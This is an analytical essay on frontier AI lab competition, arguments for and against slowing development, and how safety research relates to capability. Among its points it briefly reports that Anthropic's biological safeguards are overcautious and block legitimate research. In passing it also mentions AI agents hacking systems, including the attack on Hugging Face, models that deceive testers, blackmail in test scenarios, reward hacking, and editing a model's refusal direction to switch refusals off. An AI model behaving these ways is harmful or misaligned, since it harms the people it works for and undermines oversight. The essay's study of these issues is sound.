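In October, Amodei had argued more strongly for being in the lead. He was replying to a list of complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies on behalf of AI safety. One complaint was about the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In his reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei also agreed that Anthropic could have handled that comment and two of the other matters better. In a footnote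 to his November essay, Amodei then wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

So Amodei's argument supports owning a model good enough to compete for the same staff and customers, and a lead makes the effect stronger. Whether the lead is worth having depends on how many months of safety work the extra influence saves across the industry, compared with how many months sooner the extra competition brings critical capability. This is like the comparison between *a* and *b* in the worked example. Amodei estimates neither number.

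### Which practices have spread

The clearest documented case of one lab copying another involves embedded evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them, whatever other companies did. Altman replied that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. The White House accord later that month also recommended outside auditors. Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had previously distrusted the groups best placed to do such work.

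Anthropic cannot take all the credit. A series of hacks by OpenAI's agents had alarmed the public, and more than seven in ten voters told pollsters they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. The accord also has no legal force. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that it was no substitute for hard law. Still, OpenAI publicly made the same commitment as its closest rival.

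Other cases fit Amodei's account but are harder to interpret, because labs that face the same problem may reach similar solutions independently. In March 2023, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models past certain capability levels only if they met safety standards. This plan became its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI later adopted a broadly similar policy. Pachocki also describes a common method of alignment training in which an AI judges a model's actions against a written "spec" or "constitution", much as in Constitutional AI. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to disclose one of last summer's pauses in training, but each company had its own incidents to respond to.

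Other companies have not copied several of Anthropic's costlier choices. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that as far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell AI services to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through third countries. He also says Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that they block legitimate work, which biologists joke about. Competitors sometimes win customers by advertising that their own models are more permissive.

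Customers seem to have sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but their support did not stop two rivals from taking the work it had turned down. In February, Anthropic opposed military uses of its models such as autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and the Trump administration cut ties with it. Within hours OpenAI had signed its own deal with the Pentagon, and Google followed, as Murgia recounts in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* OpenAI claimed to have negotiated its own safeguards. Anthropic's app rose to first place in Apple's App Store, according to DT Next.

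These few cases suggest that a practice spreads more easily when a rival gives up little by announcing it. If a lab gives up business for safety, its rivals gain by taking that business, which discourages them from doing the same. Competition can also lead the more careful lab to weaken its commitments. Murgia notes that Anthropic retreated this year from its pledge to halt or withhold models whose safety it could not guarantee in advance, partly because of pressure from competitors.

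### Whether rivals copy speed as well

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic draws others into a race to the top, but says it also draws them into a race to superintelligence. The best evidence that one lab's progress speeds up another's comes from Anthropic's own release decisions. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

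Something similar happened in 2026, when Anthropic had models of its powerful Mythos class in February but did not release one to everyone until June. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei explains that stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready by then, and he estimates that Anthropic lost a significant part of a lead of several months by waiting. Alberto (2026), in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, gives a different reason, which is that Anthropic planned to release Mythos once OpenAI had better models on the market. Both reasons may be true. A lab that withholds a model to avoid pushing the frontier forward has less reason to wait once a rival has released a better one.

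In both cases the careful lab released its model after others had caught up or moved ahead. Neither case shows that a release by Anthropic made a competitor hurry, although Amodei's concession implies that this happens. In the first full week of October, less than a month after their leaders had called for slower progress, Anthropic and OpenAI launched products on the same day and Google followed a day later, as the International Business Times reported. Companies plan such launches well in advance, so the timing may be a coincidence and is not enough to show that one launch hurried another.

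### Money and standing

Frontier research is expensive, and a company that sells a popular model can pay for it. Pachocki writes that OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of very advanced AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion that July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), and Amodei hoped the company's size would help it influence the industry. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, UA.News reported.

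Some of this money reaches safety researchers. When the labs were much smaller, Alexander wrote that their safety teams did good work and that the companies funded them well and gave them the latest models. But the revenue figures do not measure how much a lab spends on safety.

The argument that frontier work gives a lab political standing rests mainly on Anthropic's Mythos model. In July 2025, President Trump warned against stopping AI with "foolish rules". By May 2026, his administration was considering a formal review of new models before release, which it later made voluntary. Alberto thinks the true catalyst for this shift was Mythos, which Anthropic said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. He also names concern about jobs and the departure of David Sacks as contributing causes. Anthropic could let the government try the model, whereas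 a university or nonprofit could only have warned that such a model was coming.

People disagree about what impressed officials. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the decision to withhold Mythos mattered more than the model's hacking skills alone. It mentions that the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. One commenter replied that politicians would have dismissed the decision as arrogance or hype if large financial institutions had not also told the US Treasury that the model was a serious matter. Another thought that Anthropic should keep gaining market share so that it could speak to governments with credibility and gather the best researchers in one place.

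On either view, the demonstration required a model more capable than any the public could use. The argument from standing is therefore the best of the three for leading, at least for a time. It is a weaker argument for staying ahead indefinitely, because Anthropic made its point with one model over a few months, mostly by not selling it widely.

A frontier laboratory's standing with government also has limits. The Straits Times reported in *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* that senior officials spoke with Anthropic's Tom Brown about safety risks three days after Amodei's September essay. But the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic as a threat to the US supply chain, said its stance on the company had not changed. Trump had also dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax".

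A more basic worry is how a company will use its influence once it depends on growth. Matuschak pointed out that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, which the 2023 essay did not discuss. Anthropic has since acknowledged part of the problem to investors. Tech Trenches reported that the company warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

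In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, published in June 2026, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of expressing concern to people who worry about AI while promising investors rapid progress. It pointed out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was important, but by 2025 OpenAI was warning that regulation would weaken America's position against China. ControlAI predicted that the companies would change little. Anthropic's later delay to pretraining is some evidence against that prediction, but the OpenAI example shows that a lab with influence over policy can use it to argue for or against regulation.

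### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate, so the result might not be safe even if every lab copied them. If he is right, competitors who match those practices will have sped up in return for protection that does not work. He thinks this trade-off is especially bad given that Amodei accepts that a company can run the race to the top from second place.

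Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is. Amodei believes that people can build AI safely through careful work, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If he is right about the difficulty, spreading good practice through the industry could remove most of the danger. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei believes this or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

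Anthropic recognised this problem in 2023. It expected to produce models that appeared aligned even on very hard tests, and wrote that this could mean either that safety was easy or that the models were deceiving their testers. It hoped interpretability would let researchers tell the difference, and called this "a big, risky bet".

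## The case against slowing down

Amodei and Altman want to stay at the frontier while slowing its advance. Their opponents reject a coordinated slowdown, though most don't object to a single lab choosing to slow down.

President Trump objects most broadly. The weekend Amodei's September essay appeared, he told reporters that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", according to TheWrap. On 14 September he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, during a conference appearance and called the concerns "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. On 29 September, the day companies signed the White House accord, he vowed that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He does not want AI companies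 to be above the law, but NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports his view that the government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over them, and that more guardrails could make America lose its lead over China.

Huang's position hardened over a few weeks. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, recalls that he first said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By 18 September he had told CBS News that AI development should go "as fast as we can" and put the risk that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reports that he also said speed was no excuse for releasing unsafe products.

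Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on 15 September that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months to work on safety and security, and had not asked other labs to wait. David Sacks had made a similar argument two days earlier. He told labs frightened of their unreleased models, "I support your decision to be responsible", but said they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission.

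Zuckerberg and Sacks therefore accept a lab slowing down alone but object to labs slowing down together. Many supporters of pacing favor a joint slowdown and oppose a solo one, because they expect a lab that slows down alone to be overtaken. The arguments about lost benefits and overhang apply to any slowdown, while the charge of regulatory capture applies only to industry-wide rules.

### Lost benefits

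If advanced AI could cure diseases and make people richer, every month of delay would harm people it could have helped. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a six-week delay would result in about 7 million deaths. The true figure would be far lower, because new treatments take years to test and reach patients, and no technology would save everyone.

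Opponents of a slowdown have talked more about growth. On 19 September Trump said AI might come to make up "as much as 25%" of American GDP, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump doubles down on AI push amid industry-wide slowdown calls*. He gave no date or source. If he is right and the whole gain arrives six weeks late, the country loses about 3% of one year's output. That is a lot of money, but the country loses it only once and still gets the gain afterwards.

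The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Altman accepts that safety measures have significant costs but thinks pacing will be "well worth" them. Whether he is right depends on how much risk a slowdown would remove. Carlsmith counted the same deaths and still favoured some years of delay, provided that each year made a catastrophe somewhat less likely. If the risk is zero, as Huang claims, delay would prevent nothing. But Huang's figure covers only the end of the world, and only until 2030, so it leaves out lesser disasters and anything that happens later.

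The harm from slowing down also depends on what a lab slows. If it delays its next model, people can keep using existing ones, which most of the economy has hardly begun to do. A ban on new data centres would be much less targeted. The Substack writer felipecalerof objects in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that such a ban would hold back the spread of weaker, safer systems and of specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

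Delay costs labs money too. In June the policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued against government limits on who could use new models. A lab earns back much of the cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens that period. Ball added that investors are building data centres on the assumption that American labs can sell to the whole world.

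The loss of profitable months is a good argument against holding back a finished model while rivals sell theirs. It is a weaker argument against delaying pretraining, because the lab hasn't yet paid for the training run. It is weaker still if every lab slows down, because the competing models that would end those months also arrive later.

### Handing over the lead

If one lab or country holds back, a less careful one may develop more powerful AI first. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told CNN in September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump has said China would benefit most from any American slowdown.

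Among American companies, this is only an argument against slowing down alone, because a limit that bound OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta equally would leave their ranking roughly unchanged. The objection is much harder to answer between countries, because even if the whole American industry slowed down, the United States would still be slowing down alone.

Amodei's best-known reply is that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. He was describing a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that America and its adversaries would both accept, and he compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. His reply leaves open what America would lose if it slowed down and China refused. In China's first public response, the foreign ministry gave him little support and criticised fear-driven calls to curb AI.

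There are still reasons to prepare for a slowdown. As felipecalerof points out, an international agreement could become possible later, or the American lead could grow until the country can slow down by itself without falling behind. Trump said on 29 September that America was already "leading by a lot". If that is true, America has more room to slow down than his argument implies.

### Overhang

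Some opponents of a pause think it would make progress more abrupt. The mechanism, which felipecalerof illustrates with a six-month pause on training runs above a certain level of capability, works like this:

1. Labs stop training models above the limit.
2. Chip designers keep improving their chips, so a training run of a given size becomes cheaper.
3. Researchers keep finding better methods, so labs need less computing power to reach a given capability.
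4. Both changes make a large run more rewarding, so investors will put more money into the next one.
5. When the pause ends, labs use these gains all at once, and progress is faster than normal until they run out.

The unused progress that builds up in steps 2 to 4 is the overhang. If capability is measured in months of normal progress, the frontier would reach level 12 in month 12 without a pause. Suppose a pause holds the frontier at level 6 from month 6 to month 12, and that better chips and methods make up for 4 of the 6 lost months. Labs then move at twice the normal speed until month 16, when they reach level 14. After that, progress returns to normal, and every later level arrives 2 months late instead of 6.

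The time labs spend in a "critical window" matters most to felipecalerof. This window is the range of capability just before models become dangerous, where preparation does the most good. If it runs from level 24 to level 30, labs cross it in 6 months, the same as without the pause. If it runs from level 8 to level 14, they cross it at double speed in 3 months, so the pause has halved the most useful time. A slowdown that instead halved the speed of progress throughout the window would extend the crossing to 12 months.

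The overhang objection is strongest against a short pause that ends before the critical window and covers only large training runs. It is weaker against a slowdown that lasts through the window, lets capabilities rise gradually, or also restricts research. felipecalerof estimates that the final training run uses only about 10% of the computing power that goes into research and development, so limiting those runs alone would leave most research on better methods untouched. Limiting all research computing would slow the build-up of new ideas, though chips would keep improving.

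A long slowdown has a different problem, which is that enforcement gets harder over time and might eventually become impossible. As chips and methods improve, breaking the limit becomes cheaper, so more companies and countries can afford to do it, and each has more to gain. The overhang would shrink by itself only if AI progress were approaching a natural limit.

Anthropic's delay to pretraining shows the effect on a small scale. Amodei expects research during the delay to recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The pause in the example also gained 2 months overall. Researchers can use those months for safety work on existing models, but the extra time is worth much less if the important work has to wait for models in the critical window, as felipecalerof suspects. He isn't sure that anyone should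 slow AI down, and offers the overhang argument as a reason to design a slowdown carefully.

### Regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and use it for their benefit. As Fair Observer's *The Economist Has Mistaken Incumbents for Markets* summarises his reasoning, a producer knows exactly what a licensing rule is worth and can afford a lobbyist, while each consumer loses too little to notice. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major long-distance airline.

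Townhall expects audits to do the same in AI, because an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a start-up cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That averages $200 million a year, a small sum next to the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised when it went public but enough to ruin most young companies. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks even "capture" is the wrong word, because big business created these rules.

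Sacks accused the labs of wanting to suspend antitrust law, which bars competitors from colluding, so they could "form a cartel". He also said METR was too closely tied to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, warned that Amodei's plan could concentrate power further. If AI is the most consequential technology in history, he wrote, its rules cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver".

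Critics also see a commercial motive. Anthropic was about to sell shares when Amodei published his September essay, and the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for "safety credibility". Sacks thought labs also feared being sued if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. Both motives are plausible, but they don't settle whether the proposed rules are good. Huang has a commercial interest too, since Nvidia sells more chips when labs build faster.

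Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, agrees with Alex Tabarrok that the standard model of regulatory capture does not fit this case. He thinks that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be best off if their own company won, so people should believe their claims of altruism, even though their plans also serve their interests. But a sincere chief executive can still propose a rule that shuts out competitors. Cowen hopes that the leading companies will roughly tie and the market will stay competitive.

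Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Perhaps unintentionally, this contradicts Sacks's view that the rules are a scheme to protect the leading labs, since rules that would bankrupt those labs could hardly protect them.

The charge is easier to judge by a proposal's details than by its author's motives. Amodei wants regulation to target frontier companies. That would spare most start-ups but still burden companies trying to join the frontier, and new competition has to come from those companies. Townhall complained that his September essay did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its products did more. In November he proposed that following the rules not protect a company from liability and that states remain free to set stricter standards. That answers part of the complaint,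 though a draft bill that Anthropic had backed raised doubts in October about whether federal rules would override state law.

Safety rules also differ from barriers to entry. In August Sacks mocked Amodei for wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license drivers, and Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) replied in its headline that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In the airline industry, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled who could fly which routes, and Congress later ended those controls but kept safety regulation. An audit resembles safety regulation, while a legal limit on how fast companies may improve their products is closer to the route controls, so on this point the critics have a stronger case against pacing than against audits.

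### Sufficient engineering

Huang considers safety a matter for engineers rather than lawmakers. He argues that people build AI systems and can therefore control them, and that the market will punish companies that release unsafe products, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg agrees and expects trust and alignment to become the most important capabilities of an AI agent, because nobody wants an agent that ignores instructions. He thinks a lab that neglects them will lose customers and may have to pay for the harm it causes. He also wants more independent evaluators, from more varied backgrounds.

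Commercial pressure is probably enough to fix many everyday faults. A coding agent that deletes its user's files will not sell well, so its maker has good reason to fix it quickly. Meta's delay to Muse shows that a lab can spend months on safety without a treaty or law requiring it.

The July attack on Hugging Face is a harder case, because it began in OpenAI's own tests and involved an unreleased model, so customers had no chance to reject it. Huang's advice not to release unsafe products would not have prevented the attack, although his August advice to labs that felt out of control might well have applied. Liability is also limited, because a company pays only after the damage is done and can pay no more than it owns.

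Audits need good measurements as well as access. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that labs must keep developing "scientifically valid" ways to test their models, and that independent auditing will remain voluntary and under company control until companies settle and publish their commitments. Pachocki's warning that labs cannot safely keep up their present pace much longer also counts against Huang's confidence. Huang may be right that engineers can solve the problem, but to show that nobody needs to slow down, he would also have to show that they will solve it before more dangerous models arrive.

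Zuckerberg rejects an industry-wide slowdown, but he says Meta has committed to spending most of its computing power on products that serve people instead of "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and that other labs could do the same. A lab that kept such a promise would limit how fast its models improve their successors, which is much of what Amodei wants the law to require.

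## How closely safety and capability progress are linked

Critics who want labs to do safety research without speeding up capabilities assume that labs can separate the two in practice, while defenders of frontier work often assume that they can't. Safety research might make models more capable, or it might stall unless models keep getting more capable. Evidence about one of these links is a poor guide to the other. For example, OpenAI could not have monitored a chain of thought before reasoning models existed, but that doesn't show that a better monitor makes a model reason better.

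### A checklist for side effects

When Hendrycks and Mazeika introduced capability externalities in 2022, they imagined a researcher trying to improve model A's score on a safety test. The researcher might produce model B, which is safer but no more capable, or model C, which is both safer and more capable by the tests used. B and C would look alike in a paper that reported only safety scores. Yet C's overall effect on safety is unclear, because a more capable model avoids some accidents but can also do more damage if misused.

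They therefore asked researchers to measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves a measure that correlates with general capability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. A method is worthwhile if it improves the balance between safety and capability. More cautious researchers could look for methods that leave capability roughly unchanged.

They also wrote a sheet for authors to fill in about their own papers, and six of its items deal with capability. Authors explain how the work improves safety more than capability, and describe one way in which it might hasten capabilities or catastrophic risks. They then tick a box for each of these statements that applies:

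- The work advances tasks that capability researchers usually study.
- It helps with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or recursive self-improvement.
- General cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do at the task.
- The work makes AI safer along with, or as a result of, gains in other capabilities.

One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked examples is adversarial training, in which researchers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. The method made classifiers harder to fool, but they were less accurate on ordinary pictures and took more compute to train, so it seemed to have no capability externality. However, Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that this safety method had since helped other researchers improve the overall performance of language models, though they considered this a one-off with little room for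 further gains.

They left the boxes for that paper blank, partly because the language-model work was not in it. This is a weakness in the checklist, since authors assess only what their own paper does, while much of the side effect comes from what other people later do with it. The checklist also relies on authors to judge themselves fairly. For their own project Jiminy Cricket, which tests whether AI agents behave morally in text-based games, the team made text generation with GPT-2 faster so that they could finish their experiments in reasonable time. Efficiency is on the list of general goals, but they left that box blank too, because other tools already gave similar speedups. They were probably right about GPT-2, but a less scrupulous team could excuse a larger gain in the same way.

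### The Safetywashing study

Two years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika joined a larger team that replaced this kind of judgment with numbers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether more capable models also score better on safety benchmarks. If they do, a lab can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as safety progress, which is what the team meant by "safetywashing". They worked in four steps:

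1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics).
2. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more because of its units.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capability score is *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂, where each *z* is its rescaled result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight.
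4. They tested the same models on safety benchmarks, scored so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation with the capability score. This compares rankings. It is 100% if the two rankings match exactly, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other.

The single capability score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so it was a reasonable summary. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a "safety" benchmark that correlates as strongly with capability is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

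| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising strong AI) | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science (used in research on supervising strong AI) | GPQA | 77.7% |
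| Avoiding discrimination in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers) written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. Those that tested what a model knows tended to correlate highly with capability, while those that tested how it tends to behave had low or negative correlations. For example, a model that can pick the ethical answer in an exam may still flatter its user. Ren and colleagues offered this distinction cautiously, because their main complaint was that plausible arguments had been a poor guide to which benchmarks tracked capability.

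How closely a safety measure tracks capability can depend as much on its formula as on its topic. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the probability a model gives and what turns out to be true. Suppose one model is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time, and another is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. Across the language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 20.1%.

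Ren and colleagues compared finished models with one another. They did not measure the effect of any safety method, so the study does not test the claim it is often used to support, that safety research raises capabilities. The high figure for TruthfulQA means that more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, but a researcher might still find a way to reduce misconceptions without improving a model's mathematics. Likewise, a low figure for jailbreaks doesn't rule out a defence that also makes models smarter. The results bear on externalities mainly through incentives, because a team rewarded for a score that tracks capability can earn its reward by raising capability.

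A high correlation can also mean that a safety property requires some capability. For example, a model can't reliably give true answers without accurate knowledge. In such cases, Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to work on something else, because larger models would probably fix the problem anyway. They added that this would not make AI safe overall, since larger models also have more knowledge about weapons. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because a benchmark that measured nothing would also have one. With only 26 models, correlations between roughly −39% and 39% could easily be due to chance.

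### Newer models

The models in that study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, came before reasoning models, so its figures are now best treated as historical. The closest later check, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. It used different safety tests and measured capability with only two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, so it is not a replication. The older study had counted GPQA as a safety benchmark.

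Capability had a 60% correlation with success at customer-service tasks, as one would expect. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −44%, so the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse. This correlation weakened to −16% when the team added newer models, for a total of 40. Capability's correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was 8% among the first 21 models and 34% among 41, with a 95% interval from 3% to 60%. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations for jailbreak resistance. The sign may have changed because labs have since put more effort into training their best models to refuse, or because the tests differ.

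*PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of how inclined models are to misuse dangerous capabilities, supports the same conclusion. Models' safety on it correlated only about 10% with their ranking on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Those votes are one of the "alignment" measures that Ren and colleagues found to track capability.

Wang and colleagues' most useful finding for the question of separation is that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which company had made them. Within a single company's models, the link between capability and safety was near zero on average. If that holds up, a lab has considerable room to make a model of a given capability safer or less safe. But the samples are small enough to mislead. An early comparison of seven models found a correlation of −64% between two of the safety tests, which suggested a trade-off,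 but the correlation was 2% when 18 models were compared.

None of these studies measures an externality directly. To do so, a team could take two copies of a fixed model, apply a safety method to one, spend the same computing power on ordinary training of the other, and report the change in both safety and capability. If many teams did this, it would be clear whether typical side effects are closer to zero or to the half a month per result that would make Conjecture's worry serious. The experiment would not capture what happens after publication. Measuring that would require going through labs' records of what went into each new model and counting how often an improvement came from a safety paper.

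### Human feedback

People argue most about reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika objected to calling users' preferences about summaries, answers and code "human values". They argued that "users prefer smarter models", so training on these preferences makes models more capable. They suggested training on more lasting values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

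Conjecture quotes Christiano as arguing that others would have developed the method anyway and that it mattered little commercially at the time. He thought imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that other quick fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He acknowledged that the details of a particular case could prove him wrong, but thought his critics had not engaged with those details.

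Conjecture answered that even obvious ideas can go unused for a long time when few people work at the cutting edge. It also used a graph to illustrate its point about small early gains. A commenter replied that the gain in the graph was not small, since it equalled between a third and a half of all the time remaining. To have such an effect, a safety researcher would have to do something like match GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's computing power.

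Conjecture then gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment. If that investment grows by 20% a year, it will be worth about $12 billion after ten years. The commenter asked why the discovery would still attract only $2 billion if somebody made it later, when the field was larger. If later discoveries attract proportionally more, making the discovery early gains only the time that others would have needed to catch up.

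Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* that some of the best base models, which have had only pretraining, did better on MT-Bench than many chat models. This fits Christiano's view that human feedback was a modest part of the total, but it is weak support because chat training includes more than human feedback and MT-Bench doesn't measure whether people will pay for a product.

Researchers could test the direct effect by training copies of one base model on the same budget, one with human feedback, one with imitation alone and one with neither. The indirect effect is probably larger and much harder to measure, because nobody can observe how well ChatGPT would have sold in 2022 if it had been trained by imitation, or how much money it would have brought into the field. Christiano seems more persuasive on the method than on its commercial consequences.

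### Interpretability

Publishing interpretability research could also speed up capability progress, because someone who understands how a model solves a problem may see how to build one that solves it better. But researchers outside the large labs can check and use only published research.

There is less evidence on transparency research than on human feedback. Ren and colleagues left it out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks to correlate. In one recent case, published transparency research was used for safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to make small models safer. To defend against jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to the "refusal direction", an internal pattern that earlier researchers had identified as controlling whether a model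 refuses.

The same knowledge would help someone switch refusals off, which is a misuse risk but would not make the model more capable. Whether interpretability also speeds up capability research depends on how often the people who design new models use it, and the labs' own research records are the best place to check. Until someone checks them, the case for withholding a particular result is strongest when that result comes with a specific change to training that improves models.

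### What extra time would buy

Slowing down gains little if safety research needs stronger models to advance. This was Amodei's objection to the pause that some people proposed in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently as agents. He writes that the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks extra time now, before models reach critical capability, could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. Society would also have longer to decide how it wants to use the technology.

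The July attack on Hugging Face supports the second half of this claim. Investigators learned from it how a large group of agents can coordinate, which they could not have learned by studying a 2023 model for longer. In the earlier shortfall example, this would mean that some of the 36 months of safety work could not begin until such agents existed.

The first half is more doubtful. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate in a 1984 report for the US Defense Department that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The report was about aircraft, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to AI, but early choices tend to be hard to reverse. Research from 2023 has also proved useful. Of the methods Chen's agents used against sycophancy, 98% trained a model on its own non-flattering answers, building on a paper from that year. For power seeking, 95% used preference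 optimisation, mostly in a form called DPO that also dates from 2023. DPO is a general way to train on preferences, so it raises the same concern about externalities as human feedback. Still, slowing down in 2023 would have given researchers more time for such work.

### The automated alignment study

AI agents can now do some of the safety research themselves, which offers another way to use extra time. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published the most detailed test so far of whether this works. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the researcher.

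They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, hallucination and reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for what the user really wants). For each failure, they gave five agents a small open model to fix. Four other agents first prepared a survey of earlier research. The five then repeated the following cycle for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped improving:

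1. An agent reads the survey and its colleagues' results, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it sees any results.
3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, checks the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and shares the result.

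A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, or (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score). A method that raised a model from 0.4 to 0.7 would score 0.5. The team combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly lowered a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

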